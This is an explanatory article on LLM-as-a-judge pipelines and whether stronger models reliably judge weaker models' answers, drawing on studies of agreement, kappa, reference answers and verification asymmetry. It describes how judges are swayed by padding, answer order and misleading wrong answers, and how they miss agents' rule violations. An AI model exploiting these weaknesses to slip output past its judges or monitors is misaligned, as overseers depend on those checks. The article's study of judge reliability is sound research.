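# Can a stronger AI model reliably judge and combine the answers of weaker ones?

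## What is a judge model, and why would a stronger one be trusted?

A judge model is a large language model (LLM) that developers use to evaluate text, usually answers written by language models. It reads a question and an answer and returns a score, a ranking, or a decision to accept or reject. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use judges to compare models, to filter training data, to reward a model during training, and to pick or combine answers before a user sees them. They often use the most capable model they can afford to judge the output of smaller or cheaper ones. In doing so, they assume that a model that is better at answering questions is also a trustworthy judge of other models' answers. That may be true for only some of these uses.

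*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of language models as judges to the problems with human raters, who are slow and expensive and often disagree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE came next. They measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text, which is cheap but works badly on open-ended questions, where two good answers may have little wording in common. Language models became a third option because they can follow written instructions about what to look for. The survey writes the judging process as ŷ = J(x, C), where J is the judge, x is the output being evaluated, C is whatever else the judge receives (the question, a marking scheme, perhaps a model answer), and ŷ is the verdict. The judge can use only x, C and what it learned in training. Newer "agentic" judges can also run code or look things up before they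 decide, but the plain version still suits ordinary written answers.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 25%, then takes 25% off the new price. A user asks what the coat costs now and by what percentage the price has changed overall. The right answer is £75, a fall of 6.25%.

Four weaker models, called generators, each write an answer, called a candidate. The first candidate gives £80 and no change, on the grounds that the two steps cancel. The second correctly gives £75 but leaves out the percentage. The third also gives £80, but is longer and neatly laid out. The fourth multiplies 1.25 by 0.75 and correctly reports a fall of 6.25%, but gives the price as £70. A simple vote would return £80, the most common price.

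The stronger model now reads the candidates. It can judge pointwise, scoring each answer alone (2 out of 10 for the first, 7 for the second, 3 for the third and 5 for the fourth), or pairwise, choosing between two answers shown together (the second over the fourth). The two methods can disagree. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that a judge may score one answer 5 and another 4, yet prefer the one it scored 4 when it sees them side by side. A judge may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. This is the first step where the pipeline relies on the stronger model's judgment. Nobody has looked up the price of the coat, so the low score for the long wrong answer depends entirely on the judge getting the sum right.

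The pipeline may then keep the candidate with the highest score. This is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of candidates generated. Here N is 4, and the pipeline returns the second answer, which has the right price and no percentage. Best-of-N selection cannot return anything better than the best candidate, and if a scoring error puts a worse candidate first, the user gets that one. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) focuses on this second problem, which arises because the pipeline acts on the judge's output, whereas in ordinary evaluation the output is a measurement for a person to read later. A judge with 60% pairwise agreement does no harm if it can only break ties among answers that have already passed some other check, but it is dangerous if it can overrule a correct majority.

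In synthesis, the stronger model instead writes a new answer from the candidates. It takes the price from the second candidate and the percentage from the fourth to produce "£75, down 6.25%", which no candidate had in full. Using this answer means trusting the stronger model's choice of which claims to keep and every sentence it adds, since nobody has scored the new text.

Finally, a judge model grades the answer, say 10 out of 10, and the developer reports the average of these grades as the system's quality. This grade must also be taken on trust, and it requires more trust if the same model chose or wrote the answer. Using a held-out judge, which took no part in choosing or combining the answers or in training the models that wrote them, avoids the problem of a model grading its own work. Some pipelines also show a judge its earlier scores when it judges again, which causes other problems.

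*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this kind, entered in a competition in answering biomedical questions. The team had previously settled yes/no questions by majority vote, with ties going to "yes". In the new system, a separate judge model scores each candidate answer from 0 to 1 on correctness, faithfulness to the retrieved documents and completeness. It adds an overall score and a short rationale, then either selects one candidate or writes a better answer out of several. The team found the judge especially effective on questions with exact answers. They also considered their internal validation of answer generation unreliable, because they had no metric that tracked human ratings well.

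The model that combines the others' answers is not always the stronger one. The same team built a second system in which several models debate and another writes the final answer. That writer was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one configuration and GPT-5.4-Nano in another. GPT-5.4-Nano is a small model, judging by its name, and it worked from a debate among models of up to 309 billion parameters.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) divides the work further. Three models answer independently, an analyst model sorts their claims into agreements, conflicts and calculations, a further step composes the answer, and separate judges grade it. The system saves the analyst's notes, so a reviewer can find where the system kept, qualified or dropped a detail, but the reported quality scores are still based on 720 verdicts by models.

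### Measuring a judge

Checking whether a verdict is right means comparing it with another verdict, called the reference label. The label comes from an answer key for the coat example, from a set of tests for a computer program, and usually from human experts for an essay.

Suppose a judge reads 100 answers, of which 80 are correct according to the reference labels. It accepts 76 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones. Three numbers describe it:

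- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts: 76/80, or 95%.
- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong answers that it rejects: 8/20, or 40%.
- Agreement is the share of all verdicts that match the reference label: (76 + 8)/100, or 84%.

84% looks respectable, but a judge that accepted everything unread would get 80%. If p is the share of answers that are correct, then

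agreement = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR,

so the figure depends on the generators as well as on the judge. Give the same judge the work of a weaker generator that is right only 30% of the time and, if its two rates stay where they were, its agreement drops to 56.5%. Anyone who wants a judge to catch the errors of weak models should look at the TNR first. Researchers also speak of agreement between two judges, or between a judge and a person, with no answer key in sight. In that case a high figure shows that the two concur, and they may concur in a mistake.

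### GPT-4 and the 80% figure

Much of the trust in judge models comes from one early result. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had six chatbots answer 80 two-part questions, ranging from creative writing to mathematics. They asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 also agreed with visitors' votes 87% of the time on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two anonymous models.

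The models involved are long obsolete, and the result was narrower than its later reputation. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, while people agreed with one another 63% of the time on the first part of the questions and 67% on the second; chance agreement would be 33%. Agreement rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap between the two models being compared widened, so the average depends a good deal on how many easy comparisons it includes. GPT-4 was also measured against human preference, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict.

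GPT-4 did much worse on questions that had a right answer. It judged pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 cases. That fell to 6 when it was told to work out the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and was then shown its solution as a reference. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when given them alone, but the wrong answers it was judging had misled it.

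The 80% finding has been repeated more widely than the maths test. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, repeats the finding almost word for word but replaces GPT-4 with GPT-4.1, without citing a new experiment.

### The case for a stronger judge

The same guide makes this assumption when it advises, "Use the most capable model to grade if you can". According to *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), developers often choose a judge by how well it answers questions or where it ranks on a leaderboard, and assume it will also judge well.

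The simplest argument for trusting a stronger judge is that it knows more. A judge that does not know the correct dose of a drug has little chance of catching a wrong one. Stronger models may also be harder to fool, as tests from 2023 suggested. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of their contents, the padding fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 21 times each and GPT-4 twice. When they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Claude-v1.

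The other argument is that checking is often easier than solving. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives the examples of a sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in and a moment to check, and a website, which a layperson can see is working even if a team of engineers took years to build it. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, treats the point as a very general principle. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Spectators can follow who is winning a match that they could never play in. Leike's most interesting example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, but separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. This is decent evidence that checking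 can be quick and fairly consistent, but weaker evidence that the committees are right, and Leike concedes that research is notoriously hard to evaluate.

Together, the two arguments suggest that a stronger judge should be more than capable of the job, because checking is easier than solving and the judge knows more than the models it checks. But the arguments are slightly in tension. If checking were always far easier than solving, a weak judge would do nearly as well as a strong one, and nobody would need to pay for the strong one. A strong judge is worth paying for on tasks where checking takes substantial knowledge or work, and on those tasks the argument that checking is easier gives the least reason to trust the judge.

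Both writers list such tasks. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Leike adds that answers built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones, and leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run it. The coat problem is like the 900-digit sum, because without an answer key the obvious way to check £75 is to redo the calculation. A key or a good set of tests makes checking easier because someone has already done the hard part. The comparison with P versus NP makes judging look easier than it is for a similar reason, since problems in NP are by definition ones whose solutions are quick to check, and medical advice comes with no such guarantee.

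### What "stronger" means

A model may count as stronger because it ranks higher on general benchmarks, is more often right on the kind of task at hand, or can solve the particular question it is judging. A model can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

A developer who chooses a judge for bug fixes by general rank may pick the model that scores lower on software engineering. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one index of general capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software engineering alone it put Astra at 164 and Fable at 167. Newer versions have since overtaken both, but the same mistake is still possible. Even if the developer picks Fable, its own fix for a particular bug might fail while a small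 model among the generators happens to find the right one. The small model is then the stronger of the two on that question, and Fable has to recognise a fix that it could not produce. It may well manage if checking is easier than solving here, but its average score on software tasks doesn't show whether it will.

A high rank also doesn't guarantee competence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

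"Stronger" is best used to mean more skilled at the kind of task when the word appears without qualification. Developers can best act on this meaning because they can measure the skill with a test on similar questions before the judge starts work. General rank is a rough guide to that skill, and it usually takes an answer key to tell whether the judge can solve the particular question it is judging. Lin and colleagues had answer keys and used them to split each judge's questions into those it had answered correctly itself and those it had not, so that they could compare its verdicts on the two groups.

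Even a model's skill at answering questions in a task may be only loosely linked to its skill at judging answers to them. *RankJudge* (2026) rated 21 judges on the Elo scale used in chess. Claude Opus 4.7 is strong at writing answers but scored 1510, well below the 1695 of Gemma 4 31B, a cheap model with openly available weights.

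## Does being better at a task make a model a better judge of it?

Models that solve more problems of a given kind usually also judge more answers to those problems correctly, as long as the problems have right answers and the scores are measured over many of them. The link is weaker when the reference labels record what people prefer. A judge's average score is also a poor guide to how well it will judge answers to a question it can't answer itself.

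### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *JudgeBench* from exam questions, logic puzzles, competition maths and programming problems that came with an answer key or a set of tests. GPT-4o answered each question several times. The team dropped every question GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one for the rest. Both answers in a pair come from the same model and read much alike, so preferring one style doesn't help a judge much. The finished set has 350 pairs.

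A judge sees each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and gets no credit if it contradicts itself. A judge that chose at random each time would score about 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero. GPT-4o scored 56.6%. Tan and colleagues call this just slightly better than guessing because they treat 50% as the score for guessing. That seems a little harsh under their own scoring rule, but 56.6% is still a poor score for a model that many developers were using as a judge.

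The team also had four models answer the questions themselves. The table gives the percentage each model got right as a solver and as a judge.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
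| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

The overall scores for solving and judging are within about two points of each other for three of the four models. This is roughly what one would expect if a judge mostly works out its own answer and picks the candidate that matches. The prompt encouraged this by telling the judges to write their own answer before comparing the two candidates. With a prompt that asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o scored 50.9%.

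All four models judged maths better than they solved it, perhaps because they could find mistakes in a written derivation by reading it. But they all judged code worse than they wrote it, by as much as 38 points, presumably because they had to read the programs without running them. There are only 42 coding pairs, but the gap is large for every model.

A model is an especially poor judge on questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs of answers from GPT-4o, but only 44.8% on pairs made from its own right and wrong answers.

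All of these models are now obsolete, and scores have since risen a lot. o3-mini, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 80.9% in Tan and colleagues' own tests. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench in spring 2026 and reported 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, even with built-in reasoning switched off or cut short. These scores come from one verdict per pair, which is more lenient (GPT-4o got 66.7% this way). But swapping the order of the answers changed the two leaders' verdicts only about 2% of the time, so the stricter rule would not have lowered their scores much. The questions and answer keys are public, and newer models may have been trained on some of them. Even so, pairs that were too hard for GPT-4o are now fairly easy for the best judges.

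### Chance, ties and Cohen's kappa

These percentages measure agreement with an answer key, and agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that would arise by chance if the judge and the reference labels each kept their own proportions of "correct" and "wrong" but assigned them at random:

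κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge in the earlier example of 100 answers produces these counts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Answer is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.84. By chance, the judge and the labels would both say "correct" 0.88 × 0.80 = 70.4% of the time and both say "wrong" 0.12 × 0.20 = 2.4% of the time, so chance agreement (p_e) is 0.728 and κ is 0.41. A judge that accepted everything would have a κ of 0. But κ, like raw agreement, depends on the generators. It falls to about 0.25 when this judge grades answers from the weaker generator, which is right 30% of the time, so κ can't replace the TPR and TNR.

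Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions behind the well-known 80% figure for GPT-4, raw agreement with human verdicts exceeded κ by 34 to 41 points for every judge. A judge with 85% agreement typically had a κ just under 0.5. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, explains only part of it. If the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) are about equally common, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.77. Ties are the likelier explanation for the rest, because their raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called a tie and their κ seems to include them.

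The original MT-Bench results support this reading. With ties counted, GPT-4's agreement with people works out to a κ of 0.49, and people's agreement with one another to about 0.45 to 0.5. So the judges in the audit do about as well as a second human would, and they may not be able to do much better.

This also helps to explain why the audit's judges changed rank so much between benchmarks. In the full table of ranks, Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, though the abstract gives the largest shift as 14. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 3rd to 13th. But a high rank on MT-Bench means very little, because all 21 judges had a κ between 0.38 and 0.51 there, with an average gap of 0.006 between adjacent ranks. On JudgeBench, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

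Across three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4), κ rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but barely moved on MT-Bench, at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46. Getting better at hard problems made these models better at judging which answers are correct, but hardly changed how well they predicted which answer people would like.

Stronger models didn't always judge better on JudgeBench either. GPT-5.4 agreed with the answer key 81.2% of the time, while gpt-oss-120B, an open model that costs about a sixteenth as much per input token, agreed 85.4% of the time. The comparison is a bit unfair to GPT-5.4, since Norman and colleagues turned off its reasoning but not gpt-oss-120B's.

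A consistent judge is also not necessarily a good one. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs of answers again, but swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four judges on four other benchmarks and likewise found none reliable on all of them. In one test, they edited transcripts of AI agents so that the agents broke the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of 16 violations, while three other judges, including the much cheaper Llama 4 Maverick, caught 14 each. With so few transcripts, this is weak evidence that Opus was the worse judge, but it should make developers hesitate before assuming that a more expensive model judges better.

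### When the judge cannot answer the question

An average can also hide where a judge's errors fall. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions, each with a reference answer, a worked solution that a judge can compare with a candidate answer. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human experts graded the 1,200 answers, failing any that contained a mistake. Five of the models then acted as judges. Because the experts had already graded the judges' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

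The table shows the judge's agreement with the experts (κ) when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair. The three columns on the right differ only in what else the judge saw.

| Judge | Did it answer correctly itself? | No reference | Its own answer | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
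| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o judged answers fairly well on questions it could answer itself and badly on the others. Phi 4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 0.67 on questions it could answer and −0.08, slightly worse than chance, on those it couldn't. With the expert's answer, GPT-4o's score on the questions it couldn't answer rose from 0.30 back up to 0.83. This shows that it could compare answers well but had lacked the solution, and that these questions weren't simply harder for anyone to judge.

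Even a strong judge is least reliable on questions it would get wrong itself, and without an answer key nobody knows which questions those are. A stronger model gets fewer questions wrong, which is a good reason to prefer one, but its judging accuracy may drop just as sharply on the ones it does get wrong. The judges Krumdick and colleagues tested are all old models now, and it would be useful to see current models' results reported separately for questions the judge gets right and wrong.

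Lin and colleagues found a similar gap when they split their judges' questions in the same way, but they caution that the questions a judge can answer are often easy ones that the weaker generators also got right, and that most judges lean towards accepting answers. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions, the share of answers their 11 judges accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. A judge with this bias looks good wherever most answers are right, whether or not it has checked them.

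To remove this effect they calculated a partial correlation, which measures how two things vary together once a third is held fixed. For each question, let G be 1 if the judge answers it correctly, J be 1 if the judge's verdict on the candidate is correct, and A be 1 if the candidate is correct (each is 0 otherwise). If r_GJ is the ordinary correlation between G and J, and so on, then

r_GJ given A = (r_GJ − r_GA × r_JA) / √((1 − r_GA²)(1 − r_JA²)).

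The result was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5. Knowing that a judge can solve a question therefore helps only a little in predicting whether its verdict on that question will be right. The judges often had the knowledge but failed to use it, apparently because the answer they were judging swayed them, much as wrong maths answers swayed GPT-4 in 2023.

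This result doesn't contradict JudgeBench, in which Tan and colleagues compared models' average scores. Lin and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores as solvers were generally better judges. The link between solving and judging is weak only when individual questions are compared for a single judge. The prompts may also matter, since Tan and colleagues told their judges to answer each question themselves first.

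### Making the judge answer first

Lin and colleagues tested that instruction. Each judge first answered the question itself, then saw that answer as a reference while grading the candidate. The partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and passed 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. They conclude that, with this method, developers can reasonably choose a judge by how well it answers questions.

Some of that rise is nearly automatic. A judge that only compares each candidate's final answer with its own will judge correctly whenever its own answer is right. When its own answer is wrong, it will reject every correct candidate and accept any that has the same wrong answer. This method ties judging accuracy closely to solving accuracy, whether or not the judge makes fewer errors overall.

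In the coat example, the judge might make the same mistake as the first candidate and calculate that the coat still costs £80. Using that answer as its reference, it would reject the correct price of £75 and accept both answers of £80. Without the reference, it might have followed the second candidate's working and changed its answer.

Krumdick and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o its own answer as a reference raised its κ from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had got right, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had got wrong. Whether a judge should answer first therefore depends on how often it is right. On MMLU-Pro, Lin and colleagues found that answering first beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for models that could solve more than about half of the questions, and they expect the threshold to differ elsewhere. A developer can test whether answering first helps a given judge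 by using a small set of questions with an answer key.

### Giving the judge a reference answer

Giving the judge a correct reference answer from outside removes most of the problem, and it can matter more than the choice of judge. When comparing pairs of answers with the experts' answers as references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B had κ values of 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.63 on questions it couldn't. GPT-4o without a reference had 0.78 and 0.30. The two models failed on different questions, so these figures aren't exactly comparable, but Krumdick and colleagues report that Qwen with a reference could judge the same set of answers better than GPT-4o without one. Qwen's advantage was larger when the judges graded answers one at a time (0.54 and 0.56, against 0.46 and 0.16 for GPT-4o). When both had the reference, GPT-4o was clearly the better judge of pairs, so the judge's strength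 still matters.

The reference has to be correct. When the team edited the experts' answers to contain an error, the judges' average κ on questions that GPT-4o could answer was 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. Answers written by GPT-4o and checked by humans did nearly as well as the experts' own (κ of 0.61 compared with 0.69), so a person may only need to verify a reference rather than write it. Leaving references unchecked is risky because models make mistakes in them. GPT-4 wrote the 40 reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its maths and reasoning questions, and 15 of them were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

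A reference can also be correct but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) looked at 26 factual answers that people had judged correct although they didn't match the references. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, judges relying on references wrongly accepted only 5 but wrongly rejected 66. A mismatch with the reference is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong than a match is that it is right.

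On tasks with many acceptable answers, showing a judge a reference answer may make its judgments worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing the judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but also showing it a correct summary removed 82% of that gain. The judge presumably treated harmless differences from the correct summary as mistakes.

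Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge the source document improved its accuracy much more than switching to a different judge did. They tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, on claims that a source document either supports or does not. The judges' balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, was between 0.57 and 0.59 without the document, where guessing would give 0.5, and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it.

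In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not contain the answer. In three separate runs, a judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the error, because the first passage included a price range. Being better at questions about building costs would not have helped the judge without the passages, since it could not know what they contained.

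### Is checking easier than solving?

Mathematical proofs are a demanding test of this claim because there is often no final answer to compare. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Annotators, most with advanced mathematical training, spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake, and marked 58% as correct. Each model then judged the steps of its own proofs. On nearly every problem, it judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly.

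Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not need to be as strong as the model it checks, but a model's score as a solver is easy to beat as a judge. A judge that accepted every step unread would be right about all the correct steps and wrong about all the others, so its score as a judge would equal its score as a solver. It only has to reject a few wrong steps, and fewer correct ones, to score higher as a judge.

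The results on the full set of proofs are more informative and favour strong judges. GPT-5's TPR and TNR were both above 78%. Claude Sonnet 4's published averages imply a TPR of about 97% and a TNR of about 44%, and GPT-4.1's imply about 98% and 14%. The weaker judges accepted nearly all the correct proofs, but also most of the flawed ones. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had shown that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true in general, and a fairly strong open model accepted the step without comment. The judges ranked roughly in order of their ability to solve hard maths problems, which led Pandit and colleagues to suggest that a judge may need a certain level of solving skill before it can find errors at all.

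Having the same judge reason more about a proof also helped. Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest increased its balanced F1, a score that is low if either TPR or TNR is low, from 61 to 75. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, so for these judges, repeated quick checks did not replace careful checking.

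Cheaper judges can be good enough if the verdict is simple. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared models' verdicts on 200 proofs with human grades. The best cheap judges were not measurably worse than frontier models at deciding whether a proof passed, though the sample was too small to rank the top judges. The frontier models were better at ordering proofs by quality. Their scores had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.70 to 0.72, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap judges.

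Developers can also train a model specifically to judge. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% as an ordinary judge, and a version trained to score answers reached 62.3%, ahead of GPT-4o. Part of that gain comes from the test's design, because a model that scores each answer separately can't change its verdict when the answers are reordered. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests models that write no answer or explanation and return only a probability for each possible verdict. On a pool of questions from JudgeBench and two other benchmarks, JEV was right 88.3% of the time, and the best open model of the same kind reached 89.0%.

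## Are weaker models' mistakes easier to catch?

Weaker models' mistakes are usually easier to catch. Judges reject a larger share of wrong answers when a weak model wrote them, and they reject more correct answers when the questions are hard. A judge's TPR and TNR therefore vary in practice, whereas the earlier example assumed they would stay at 95% and 40% with a weaker generator. A strong judge is most useful for checking weak generators on questions that are neither trivial nor very hard.

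### Fifteen models judging one another

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, each as both a generator and a judge of answers. The questions came from 12 benchmarks with known answers: 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 questions on logic, reading and graduate-level science. Each model answered every question 64 times. The researchers measured a model's strength by its pass rate, the share of its answers that were correct, and how easy a question was by the average pass rate of all the models. The judges then graded eight answers from each generator to each question, half of them correct where possible. They had no answer key and explained their reasoning before giving a verdict.

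The generator's strength mostly affected how often judges rejected wrong answers (the TNR). On maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Most judges accepted over 70% of correct answers from any generator, and slightly more from strong ones. Strong models tend to fail on harder questions, which could have skewed the comparison, so Zhou and colleagues calculated the TNR only on questions that every generator had got wrong at least once.

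In one of their examples, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, but then added in the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, but the rest of its reasoning was consistent and led to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer and repeated the claim that both numbers must be odd, although it had solved the same problem correctly when judging Llama's answer.

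To see whether this was typical, the team had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, elementary mistakes and missing final answers. It found fewer of these errors in stronger generators' answers. That supports the explanation, though GPT-4.1-mini is itself a judge and may have overlooked more errors in the stronger models' answers.

The drop from 68% to 17% may have other causes too. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that judges accept more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resemble their own. But nearly all the judges in the 15-model test, including those from other developers, had a lower TNR on stronger generators, so resemblance can't fully explain the drop. Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute. If a key is wrong, a correct answer counts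 as an error, and a judge that accepts it appears to have made a mistake. Strong generators make few real errors, so these false errors would make up a larger share of their total.

*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compares models within one family, using a detector that scores a model's reasoning as it unfolds. It reports that the detector flagged 80.2% of Llama 3 8B's wrong solutions before the final answer, but only 35.7% of Llama 3 70B's. The detector isn't a judge in the usual sense, but it too had more trouble with the larger model's errors.

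### How many accepted answers are correct?

A pipeline that uses a judge as a filter keeps the answers the judge accepts. If p is the share of candidates that are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)).

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and the judge has a TPR of 0.95. It accepts 475 of the 500 correct answers. With a TNR of 0.68, it also accepts 160 wrong ones, so about 75% of the accepted answers are correct. With a TNR of 0.17, it accepts 415 wrong ones, and only about 53% are correct, three percentage points more than without the judge.

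A strong generator would normally get more than half of its answers right, so the table includes a more realistic case. The two TNRs come from Qwen2.5-72B, and the other inputs are made up.

| Generator | Correct before judging | TNR | Correct among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 0.68 | 75% |
| Strong, but no more accurate | 50% | 0.17 | 53% |
| Strong and more accurate | 80% | 0.17 | 82% |

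Filtering shrinks the strong generator's lead from 30 points to 7. It multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by TPR / (1 − TNR), which is about 3 for the weak generator and 1.14 for the strong one. If TPR is no higher than 1 − TNR, filtering leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it.

The formula also shows why wrongly accepting an answer usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting one. If the TPR in the weak generator's case fell from 0.95 to 0.80, 71% of the accepted answers would still be correct. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about judges that check reasoning one step at a time. A system that accepts a wrong step builds on it, while one that rejects a correct step can often ask the generator to try again. They prove that, under certain conditions, a judge trained on a weak generator's output can make the combined system much more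 accurate than the generator alone, as long as the generator has some chance of producing each correct step. Wrong rejections matter more when correct answers are rare, because the judge may reject the only one.

Asking the same judge several times doesn't necessarily fix a low TNR. Suppose the judge accepts 32% of wrong answers, and the pipeline keeps only answers that it accepts three times. If every wrong answer has an independent 32% chance of passing each time, only about 3% get through. But if the judge accepts the same 32% every time, all of those still get through. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the cases in between by giving each wrong answer its own chance of being accepted. It recommends measuring these chances on the generator's own mistakes, because a judge that is good at catching other errors may still miss the ones this generator tends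 to make.

### Weak generators with a strong judge

Zhou and colleagues tested how far a judge can make up for a weak generator. They had GPT-4o filter each generator's 64 answers to a question, then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer was correct. If GPT-4o rejected all 64, they used the generator's unfiltered accuracy instead.

On 181 maths problems that the 15 models solved 70% to 80% of the time on average, Gemma2-9B started 10.3 percentage points behind Gemma2-27B. Filtering with GPT-4o cut that gap by about three quarters, to 2.5 points. This was one of the better results. Across all the questions in each subject, filtering usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator.

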